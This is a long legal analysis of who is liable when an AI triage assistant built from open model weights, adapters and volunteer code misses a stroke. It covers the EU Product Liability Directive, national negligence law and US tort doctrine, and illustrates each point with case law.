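A company could use a foundation to escape its duties. It could donate a model, keep earning money from the hosted version and leave the foundation to answer questions without the staff or records to do so. The Cyber Resilience Act's protection from fines would make this more attractive.

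These objections are more about what the steward should be responsible for than whether the role should exist. A workable version would keep the original company's duties as a model provider, require it to hand over its documentation with the weights, and limit the steward to versions, records and warnings. Foundations already do similar work for agent software. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over three founding projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and Block. They include a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools, but none is a set of model weights.

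### When certifiers have been liable

A certifier that works carelessly takes on risk of its own. The best-known European example involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and made eight inspections, all announced in advance. PIP collapsed in 2010, and injured women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland because PIP could not pay.

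Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers known as notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The Court left it to national law to decide when a certifier that failed to do so must compensate patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body's duties also protect patients, so a culpable breach can lead to liability.

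A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in May 2021. One issue was whether the auditors should have noticed that PIP's purchases of approved gel did not match its production.

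An assessor of the triage assistant could face a similar question. If the test report covers 300 emergencies and none of the callers has slurred speech, the assessor can see the gap by reading the report. An assessor that noticed it and still issued the certificate would have a weak defence, while one that received false test results with no sign of a problem would have a much better one. Medical device law has become stricter since the PIP case and now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

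U.S. courts have allowed negligence claims over safety seals for decades. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), the court let a man injured by an exploding extinguisher sue Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently misrepresenting the shoes' quality, but rejected her strict liability claim because the publisher had neither made nor sold them.

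Organisations that publish safety standards can be liable too. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion. New Jersey's highest court upheld a jury verdict that assigned 30% of the fault to the association, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them. A foundation that set safety rules for open medical models and checked whether projects followed them could face a similar argument, even if it charged nothing.

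### Licensed private assessors

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The state would set the outcomes these regulators must achieve and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed voluntary certification of AI models and applications. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify them. As first drafted, the bill gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back in May 2025, and it did not become law that year.

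Supporters hoped that the defence would persuade developers to accept stricter checks than the law required. A single certificate could have removed a small firm's risk of facing a claim it could not pay, as in version B. But the stroke patient would then have borne the €900,000 loss unless someone else was liable. Neither the patient nor their family had any say in choosing the assessor.

A defence of this kind makes the quality of the assessor far more important, because developers choose and pay for the certificate, just as PIP was TÜV Rheinland's customer. The threat of losing its licence might keep an assessor careful, but a regulator would usually learn of poor work only after people had been hurt. An assessor that owed compensation for negligent certification would have a reason to refuse to certify the triage assistant before the first call.

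## Compensation under the EU's product liability rules

The stroke patient has lost €900,000 and wants compensation. A certificate or a skipped test can be evidence, but the claim depends on strict liability for defective products, which *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends to software. The patient has to show that the directive covers the assistant and this kind of harm, that the assistant was defective, and that the defect caused the loss. There must also be a defendant without a valid defence.

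### Products from 9 December 2026 onwards

The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. As first published, it applied only after 9 December, while the 1985 directive continued to cover products from before that day, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

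Which rules apply depends on when the product was put into service, not on when the injury occurred. If the clinic group put its assistant into service in November 2026, the old rules would apply even if the patient called in 2029. Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product.

A substantial modification can move an integrator from the old rules to the new ones without the integrator noticing. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the change, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. If the clinic group replaces the base model in March 2027 and the change is substantial, the new rules cover the assistant from then on.

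A directive works through national law, as Covington (2025) explains. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found the 27 member states at very different stages:

| Stage | States |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
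| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished implementing the directive. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the new law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Other states may also have acted in the autumn. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

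If a state misses the deadline, its existing national law stays in force. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, but an unimplemented directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A patient could therefore not rely on it against the firm in version B, but might be able to rely on it against the clinic group in version A if the group belongs to the public health service. In *Marshall* (1986), the Court of Justice let a dietician rely on a directive that Britain had not properly implemented, because her employer was a public health authority.

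The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of someone liable. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market or went into service, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If the maker is anonymous, the three-year period may never start, but the ten-year period still runs.

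### Which harm counts

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself, to property the victim used only for work, or to data the victim used for work at all. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies.

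The stroke patient has suffered a personal injury, so the claim includes the cost of care and lost income. National law determines how to calculate these sums and whether the patient can also recover money for pain and suffering. An insurer that has already paid the patient can take over the claim.

A hiring tool can do serious harm that the directive does not cover. Suppose the retailer in CERRE's recruitment case uses a tool that ranks a woman last because it learned from past decisions that most managers were men. She loses a job worth €30,000 a year. Recital 24 of the directive excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination when they occur on their own. If the rejection caused medically diagnosed depression, she could claim for treatment and for income lost through the illness. She probably could not claim the €30,000, because the ranking, not the illness, caused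 that loss. Equality law or data protection law would be a better basis for her claim.

Both the hiring tool and the triage assistant are high-risk under the AI Act, so a provider can owe all the Act's safety duties for a system whose typical victims have no claim under the directive. The same applies to AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money.

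### When a triage assistant is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The injured person's own expectations do not matter. A court looks at all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and which other products would be used with it.

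This test helps with the problem of many hands because the patient has to show that the finished assistant was unsafe, but not which part was at fault. In the ten-question call, the adapter and the framework both work as their authors described, yet the assistant hangs up before asking about a weak arm.

If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court must also consider any failure to prevent it. The directive's example is a smoke alarm. A triage assistant is similar, since clinics use it partly to notice emergencies.

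The integrator will probably answer that no triage is perfect. Suppose its assistant misses 1% of emergencies and the clinics' receptionists used to miss 3%. A court might find no defect because patients are safer on average, or it might ask whether anyone should expect a triage system to let a caller with a drooping face and a numb arm wait. The directive does not settle which approach is right. The patient's argument is stronger if the caller described textbook signs of a stroke, because callers know nothing about error rates. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when software errors justify compensation.

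According to Recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a general recorded disclaimer that the assistant "may make mistakes" would not protect the integrator.

One patient's successful claim may help later claimants. A court can find a product defective without examining the item itself if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice accepted this for pacemakers in 2015. Every clinic that runs the same version of the firm's assistant has the same weights, so the argument should be easier to make for software than for pacemakers.

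**Learning and updates.** A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and a court assesses the product's safety up to the moment that control ends. Wagner argues in an expert statement to the Bundestag that this makes the concept of defect dynamic. If the firm in version B can update the assistant at every clinic, it is responsible for faults that appear long after the sale. If it designed the assistant to keep learning from calls, it is also responsible for dangerous behaviour it did not expect.

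The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied an update needed for safety cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. Integrators that freeze their versions to keep their test results valid therefore still need to watch for reported faults and release a fix when a fault affects patients. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

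### Who the patient can sue

Article 8 lists the possible defendants:

| Provision | Who is liable | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| 8(1)(a) | The manufacturer | The clinic group (A) or the firm (B) |
| 8(1)(b) | The manufacturer of a defective component | Possibly the base model company |
| 8(1)(c) | For a manufacturer outside the EU: its importer, its authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods | Possibly a representative of the base model company |
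| 8(2) | Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | A clinic that rebuilds the firm's assistant |
| 8(3) | A distributor, if no liable party in the EU is identifiable and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | A reseller of the firm's assistant |
| 8(4) | An online marketplace that appears to be the seller or to control it, on the same condition as a distributor | An app store that sells the assistant to private users |

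A repository that only lets people download free files does not arrange sales between traders and consumers, so Article 8(4) should not apply to it. Denmark wants to keep its own rule for distributors. Reed Smith describes a proposal that would require a distributor to prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

**Putting a name on the product.** Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trade mark on it counts as its manufacturer. In a 2022 case about a coffee machine that caught fire, the Court of Justice applied the old version of this rule to Philips, whose trade mark was on the machine, although a subsidiary had made it. A clinic in version B that renames the assistant and presents it to callers as its own risks being treated as the manufacturer too. Under the AI Act, a contract can leave the provider's duties with the firm when a clinic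 rebrands the assistant, but no contract between them can take away the patient's claim against the clinic.

**Free code with an excluded author.** Suppose a bug in the volunteers' agent framework cut the call short. The volunteers are outside the directive because they published the code without any commercial activity, and so never placed it on the market. But under Article 8(1), a manufacturer's liability covers defective components that it built into its product or allowed others to build in, and Recital 15 applies this to free software. A manufacturer that puts the volunteers' code into a commercial product can therefore be liable for the code's defects.

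The rule puts the loss on the party that chose the code, could test it and benefits from using it. It is harsh on an integrator that tested carefully, but the alternative would be worse for patients because an integrator could then reduce its liability by replacing paid components with free ones.

The rule covers only components within the integrator's control. If a clinic finds an adapter online and adds it to the assistant it bought from the firm, the firm is responsible for the adapter only if it authorised or agreed to the addition. Making the addition technically possible, or recommending certain brands, is not enough under Recital 18. Without that consent, the adapter's author is not liable either. The patient would then have to argue that the clinic had substantially modified the assistant and so had become a manufacturer itself.

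**The company that released the weights.** The patient can sue the base model company as a component manufacturer if four conditions hold:

- **The weights are a component.** The definition covers any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone builds into a product, so the patient may not need to prove that weights are software. The company could reply that they are only information. Recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not mention providers of models.
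- **The release was commercial.** This is disputed for free weights that bring in paying customers.
- **The integrator controlled the integration.** In versions A and B it did, since it downloaded and installed the weights itself.
- **A defect in the weights made the assistant defective.** Someone has to show where the fault came from.

The last condition will usually be the hardest to meet. If the base model ranks stroke calls correctly and the error appears only after the training on forum posts, the company has a good defence. If the base model already makes the error, the company can argue that nobody is entitled to expect safe triage from a general-purpose model. Article 11(1)(f) also exempts a component manufacturer if the defect is attributable to the design of the whole product. The company is most exposed to liability if it promoted the model for medical use.

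The company is outside the EU, so a judgment against it may be hard to enforce. The AI Act requires foreign model providers to appoint a representative in the EU, who could arguably count as an authorised representative under the directive and be liable alongside the company. But open releases that meet the AI Act's conditions are exempt from this requirement, so the patient may have no defendant in the EU.

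Defendants liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole €900,000 from any one of them and leave them to settle their shares later. An outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce a defendant's liability. If someone had planted false posts in the patient forums, the firm would still owe the full sum.

### Proving the claim

Under Article 10(1), the patient must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That would be nearly impossible without the integrator's records, so Article 9 lets the patient ask the court to order the integrator to disclose them. The patient must already have sued and must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Here, a recording of the call and a hospital report on the delay should be enough.

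The order may cover logs, test reports and risk assessments. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the integrator to present the material in an understandable form and to compile new documents from its data. Reed Smith warns that in many member states, messages with in-house lawyers are not protected from disclosure, so a lawyer's email advising against a launch could be used as evidence.

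Disclosure under Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The firm never had a description of the adapter's training data, so it cannot disclose one. Disclosure also applies only to the parties to the case, since Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. To get the base model company's records under Article 9, the patient would have to sue that company too.

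**Presumptions of defect.** A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle.

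The second presumption helps the patient claim compensation when a safety duty was breached. If the clinic group never tested the assistant's accuracy, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, the patient can use that failure to establish a defect. The patient can also use missing logs if the law required the product to keep them. A missing copyright policy would not help, because it is unrelated to strokes. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the patient cannot rely on a breach of them, but could rely on a breach of medical device law if the assistant is a medical device.

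The incomplete files described earlier are therefore a risk in court as well as with regulators. An integrator that could not document its training data may have breached the data governance rules, which are meant partly to prevent harmful errors. The integrator could respond that poor documentation does not make a product unsafe. The patient would answer that the requirement protects health, so the presumption applies.

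If a patient has obtained disclosure but still faces excessive difficulties in proving the case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. The patient must show only that the presumed fact is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The patient does not have to explain how the assistant works or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

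This provision should especially help people harmed by assembled systems. If nobody can say how the adapter, the forum posts and the base model interacted, the patient clearly has difficulty proving the claim, and the integrator no longer benefits from its own ignorance. The integrator can still contest that difficulty or rebut the presumption. With frozen versions and full logs, it could replay the call and show, for example, that a receptionist had changed the ranking by hand.

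According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". Article 3 generally bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, as a missed stroke typically causes severe disability. The integrator could answer that the patient would have been disabled anyway. For example, if prompt treatment would have prevented the disability in 40 of 100 similar patients, it would more likely than not have failed for any one of them.

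Whether that is enough to rebut the presumption depends on the national standard of proof. In a country whose courts compensate a lost chance of recovery, the patient might receive 40% of the loss, or €360,000, instead of the full amount or nothing. For both patients and integrators, medical evidence is therefore likely to matter as much as evidence about the model.

### Defences that may work and terms that do not

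The integrator cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful, held a certificate or followed the AI Act. Complying with the law is a defence only if doing so caused the defect, for example if a law had required the assistant to end every call after ten questions.

A manufacturer is also exempt if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market or went into service. This defence is narrow for software because it fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A firm that ships the assistant once and has no means of updating it can still use the defence.

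Someone who substantially modifies a product is not liable if the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. A clinic that adds a booking function to the firm's assistant could use this defence if the old ranking software assessed the stroke incorrectly.

A defendant is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time the product reached the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the defendant knew. A firm of 20 people therefore cannot defend itself by saying it had never read the research showing that small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

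The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. An integrator's argument that no one can look inside a model and find a particular fault is therefore weak, because testing the assistant on recorded stroke calls could have revealed the defect. The defence is stronger where a fault appears only under a rare combination of words that no reasonable set of tests would include. Even then, the defence ends once researchers publish a way to find such faults, if the integrator can still update the assistant.

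States may limit or exclude this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

**Contracts and licences.** Article 15 prevents anyone from limiting or excluding liability to the victim by contract, and national law may not cap it. Terms of sale that limit the firm's liability to the price of the software therefore have no effect on the patient's claim, and neither does an open-source licence that supplies the work "as is". If the volunteers started to sell the framework, the licence would not protect them from an injured patient's claim.

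The patient's own conduct can still reduce the compensation. According to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*, the German bill gave failure to install a safety update as an example. A person who runs an assistant at home has updates to install, unlike a caller to a clinic.

### The claim in versions A and B

In **version A**, the patient sues the clinic group, which is a manufacturer because it made the assistant for its own use. The group may reply that it provided a medical service and the directive does not cover services. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid made in another hospital under the same owner, and the fluid ruined the kidney before the transplant. The Court held that using the fluid only within its own publicly funded service did not exempt the owner from product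 liability.

*Veedfald* concerned the old directive, but the new one also treats those who make a product for their own use as manufacturers, and it confirms that publicly funded services can count as commercial activity. The claim in version A is therefore strong, at least where the state has implemented the directive. If the group consists of several companies, the patient should find out which developed the assistant and which put it into service, and sue both if they are different companies.

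In **version B**, the patient sues the firm. The clinic that took the call is not normally a manufacturer or distributor, because it used the assistant without passing it on. It becomes a manufacturer if it put its own name on the assistant or substantially modified it. If the clinic caused the error by fine-tuning the assistant on its own recordings without the firm's permission, and the modification was substantial, the clinic is liable. The firm then has a good defence as long as the error did not exist when it sold the assistant. If the firm sold fine-tuning as a feature, it authorised the change and both could be liable.

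The firm cannot pass the blame to the base model company in front of the patient. At most, the patient gains a second defendant.

### Is there nobody to sue in version C?

Suppose a man runs the community's build at home, and his mother describes the signs of a stroke to it. It tells her that she can wait. On the facts as given, she seems to have no claim under the directive:

- Her son is not liable as a manufacturer, because he used the assistant privately and not in the course of a commercial activity.
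- The community is excluded if it developed and published the build outside any commercial activity.
- The adapter's author and the framework's volunteers are excluded for the same reason.
- The repository made nothing and sold her nothing.
- Whoever collected the forum posts supplied information, which is not a product.

The remaining possible defendant is the company behind the base model. The component rule does not fit neatly, because it is written for cases where the finished product has a manufacturer, and the community's build is outside the directive. But the weights may themselves be a product. Recital 36 allows a claim against the manufacturer of a component that is also a product, though it refers to a part that someone added outside the control of the finished product's manufacturer. If a court treated weights as software and the free release as commercial, the mother could sue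 the company directly. She would still have to show that the weights were defective, and the fine-tuning on forum posts is the more obvious possible source of the defect.

She also has a better chance if someone made money from the build. A shop that sold her son a small computer with the assistant already installed would have put the free software into a commercial product, and could be liable as its manufacturer or, if it only resold the device, as a distributor. A community member who charged for a medical edition could be liable for that edition. The whole community could lose its protection if it required users to send in call recordings. Her lawyer should therefore trace the money and data before examining the code.

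Evidence would be easier to get than in the other versions. Her son has the weights, the software and perhaps the logs on his own computer, so an expert could replay the conversation without a disclosure order. She may be able to prove which step introduced the error, but the directive may not cover whoever carried out that step.

Nobody is therefore liable under the directive if the community was truly non-commercial, nobody sold the build, and the fault did not come from weights that a company released commercially. These conditions are plausible for a hobby project. The directive leaves open claims under other national law, such as negligence. Article 8(5) also allows states to compensate victims through existing or new national schemes when nobody is liable, preferably without public money. States do not have to do this, and the mother has no right to this compensation unless her country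 has a scheme that covers her case.

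## Claims for negligence and product claims in US courts

The mother in version C may have no claim under the EU directive, because the people who built her son's assistant never sold it. She could still sue someone for negligence. National law governs that claim in the EU, while in the United States it is mostly a matter of state law, and each state has separate rules on negligence and on defective products.

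### Carelessness under European national law

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over harm from AI easier. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Claimants would still normally have had to prove the fault itself. The Future of Life Institute objected that this would leave victims of general-purpose systems with little chance in court, because providers know much more than victims, and recommended strict liability instead. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

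Negligence claims therefore depend on each country's own rules. In Germany, section 823(1) of the Civil Code requires anyone who negligently injures another person's body or health to pay compensation. The injured person normally has to prove the negligence. However, since a 1968 case about a contaminated chicken vaccine, German courts have required the manufacturer of a defective product to show that it was not at fault. Courts developed this rule for businesses because outsiders cannot see into a manufacturer's production. That reason also applies to a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model alone, but it is uncertain whether a court would extend the rule to hobbyists.

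Section 823(2) covers anyone who breaches a law meant to protect other people. A breach of the AI Act can support such a claim only if the duty breached protects individuals and not just the public at large. The patient has a good argument that the rules on risk management, accuracy and human oversight protect individuals, because protecting health and safety is one of the Act's stated aims. The argument is much weaker for a duty such as registering the system in a database.

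Case law on other EU rules helps the patient. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the rules on approving new cars also protect individual buyers, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then let buyers of cars with illegal emissions software claim compensation under section 823(2). Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act protects individuals in the same way. If courts decide that it does, section 823(2) could also cover purely financial losses, which the directive excludes. The woman whom the hiring tool ranked last might then recover some of her lost salary.

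This route is available only once the high-risk duties apply, and only against a provider. If the build in version C has no provider, the mother has to rely on section 823(1). She could argue that anyone who publishes a build for ranking medical emergencies must first test it on emergencies.

### A US negligence claim against each contributor

If the same call takes place in an American state, the patient has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Under the Restatements, influential summaries of US law by the American Law Institute, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan applies this duty to the release of a model, whether or not the developer charges for it,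 unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

| Contributor | What the patient could call careless | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Base model company | Releasing the model without testing its answers to medical questions | The integrator's later changes |
| Adapter's author | Offering an untested adapter for medical conversations | Nobody knows who the author is |
| Framework volunteers | Ending every call after ten questions | They could hardly foresee a stroke call |
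| Scraper of forum posts | Publishing strangers' medical advice as training data | Courts rarely hold people liable for publishing information |
| Repository | Ignoring reports that a file was dangerous | Federal law protects websites that host other people's content |
| Integrator | Not testing the assistant on stroke calls | None of importance |
| Clinic that bought the assistant (version B) | Letting it turn callers away without a nurse's review | It may have reasonably trusted the firm's test results |

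Foreseeability explains most of the differences between the contributors. Anyone who publishes an adapter for medical conversations should expect sick people to use it. The volunteers wrote a framework for any kind of agent, and a limit of ten questions is harmless in a program that books restaurant tables. The claim against them would be much stronger if they had ignored a user's report that the limit cut off emergency calls. Being amateurs would not help them, because negligence law generally does not lower the standard for beginners.

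### When a later modifier breaks the chain

The base model company will argue that the integrator's fine-tuning caused the injury. In US law, a later act can break the chain of causation and free the earlier party from liability. It normally doesn't if the risk of such an act is what made the earlier conduct careless, even if the later act was negligent or criminal. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that a laboratory keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

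A company that publishes weights so that others can fine-tune them can hardly argue that fine-tuning was unforeseeable. It has a better defence if the integrator's particular changes were reckless, such as training a triage system on unchecked forum posts and removing the nurse who reviewed its rankings. A clear warning not to use the model for triage would strengthen that defence by showing that the company took care and that the integrator ignored the warning.

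The patient also has to show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If the base model company skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the patient must prove that the tests would have led the company to fix the fault or withhold the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this is so hard to prove with opaque models that developers should be strictly liable.

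Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement to prove causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. The court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. If a firm never tested its assistant on stroke calls and the assistant then missed a stroke, a jury could draw the same inference.

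Open weights can make it harder to prove which model was involved. If criminals use a model for a cyberattack, a company that offers the model through its own online service may have logs of their requests, whereas a company that published the weights has none. As Ramakrishnan points out, developers may therefore face less legal risk if they choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law, unlike strict liability, partly offsets this incentive because a jury can find the decision to publish the weights careless in itself. In the triage case, the integrator knows which files it used, so identifying the model is hardly a problem.

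Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, because their records could later show that they knew of a danger. A volunteer who lists an adapter's known faults warns integrators but also creates evidence of having known about them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm is not enough and that the government should require developers to investigate risks in advance.

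### Whether software and weights are products

Under US product liability law, an injured person can sometimes recover without proving negligence, but only if the item that caused the harm is a product. Courts disagree about whether software qualifies. A Missouri appeal court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal court in California treated some design features of social media platforms as products in litigation over social media addiction. That same year, a California state court decided that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

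*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) helps the scraper and the people who wrote the forum posts. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeal court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be one. Weights lie somewhere between the two. They are a file of numbers learned from text, but they also determine how the assistant behaves, which makes them more like software than a book.

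Even if model weights are a product, product liability applies only if they are sold or distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release is arguably commercial if the company publishes the model to gain a business advantage, such as more demand for something else it sells. Without a commercial motive, the release is almost certainly outside product liability, and the patient has to prove negligence. The EU directive similarly distinguishes commercial from non-commercial releases.

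Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan sees a drawback. The law makes everyone in a product's chain of distribution liable, not just the manufacturer. If a free release counted, a hobbyist who built a free app on someone else's defective model would apparently be liable for the model's defects too. The community members in version C would be in that position.

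Product law also focuses the jury on the finished product's design. In a typical California case, jurors compare the design's risks and benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. Ramakrishnan points out that developers do not design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, because training finds them by automated trial and error. The patient's real complaint may be that nobody tested the model properly. A jury can address that more directly in a negligence claim, by asking what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

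### The component-parts rule

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability protects companies that sell parts. Under this rule, the maker of a sound component is not liable just because someone else built a dangerous product from it. The rule has two exceptions:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

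In *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978), Ford made a truck's cab and chassis, and another company turned them into a refuse truck without a reversing buzzer. The truck backed into a worker. The appeals court considered industry custom, the companies' relative expertise and which of them could more practically have installed the buzzer, and ruled for Ford.

The base model company has a similar defence if its model ranks stroke calls correctly before anyone fine-tunes it. Publishing general instructions would probably not count as substantial participation, but helping the firm in version B tune the model for triage could. The adapter's author has less protection because the adapter was made for medical conversations. *Tainted Source Code* (Bryan Choi, 2025) cites a survey of cases in which courts spared suppliers from liability for standard parts that were not designed for a particular kind of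 finished product.

Choi thinks responsibility should sometimes go to the supplier, because the people who maintain open-source code often know best how it works and how it fails. By that reasoning, the integrator should be responsible for a poor ranking of strokes, which it could have found by testing. But if someone had hidden a trigger in the base model that makes it misbehave on a rare phrase, the company would be the better choice, because an integrator would be unlikely to find the trigger.

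### The first AI rulings concern vendors

Ramakrishnan describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as the first major injury case about chatbots built on general-purpose models. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to characters on the Character.AI app, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested that allegation.

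In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court found no evidence of negligence and took into account OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked down for a dropped phone before a fatal crash. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla partly liable despite the driver's carelessness, assigning a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

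Character Technologies, OpenAI and Tesla are vendors and could update their systems. Google was a supplier, but the plaintiffs accused it of close involvement, which a company that only publishes weights can deny. None of these rulings determines how a court would treat an anonymous adapter or a volunteer framework.

### Licence terms and injured strangers

Open licences typically supply the work "as is" and exclude the author's liability. Choi notes that since the mid-1990s US courts have generally enforced such terms in software contracts, particularly when the loss is purely financial. If the clinic group sued the framework's volunteers over refunds it had to give patients after the software crashed, these terms would be a strong defence.

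A contract clause binds only those who agreed to it. In version C, the son downloaded the build and may have accepted its licence, but his mother, the stroke patient, only described her symptoms and agreed to nothing. If the assistant gave them both the same bad advice, the community could rely on the clause against him but not against her.

The clinics could not easily solve this by asking callers to accept similar terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a charitable hospital made a patient sign away any negligence claim when it admitted him. California's highest court refused to enforce the agreement, partly because a sick person has no real power to negotiate. German law is stricter. Standard terms there cannot exclude liability for negligently injuring someone, so even the son might have a claim.

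The clause can still help the volunteers indirectly against a stranger's claim. It shows that they told the integrator not to rely on their work without checking it, which makes the integrator's failure to test look worse.

### Should free code have special protection?

Choi argues that US law has already tried and abandoned the common idea that volunteers who give their work away should not have to pay when it goes wrong. Massachusetts gave charities immunity from injury claims in 1876, and about forty states had followed by 1938. From the 1940s most states abolished the immunity, partly because liability insurance had become easier to get and partly because doing good in general does not excuse a particular injury. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) extends the argument to openly released models.

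Choi's closest comparisons are to donated food and blood. Legislators worried that fear of lawsuits would deter food donors, and all fifty states passed laws to protect them. A 1996 federal law protects people who give apparently wholesome food in good faith, but not those who are grossly negligent or intend harm. Almost every state rules out strict liability for blood but still allows negligence claims.

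Choi would hold people who donate code to a standard of reasonable care, possibly that of a software professional. Platforms that host code would have a duty of care like that of a blood bank, which could include verifying identities and scanning files for vulnerabilities. People who share code for research would have a safe harbour. Choi expects the duty on platforms to have the greatest effect, because many individual contributors have no money or are out of a court's reach.

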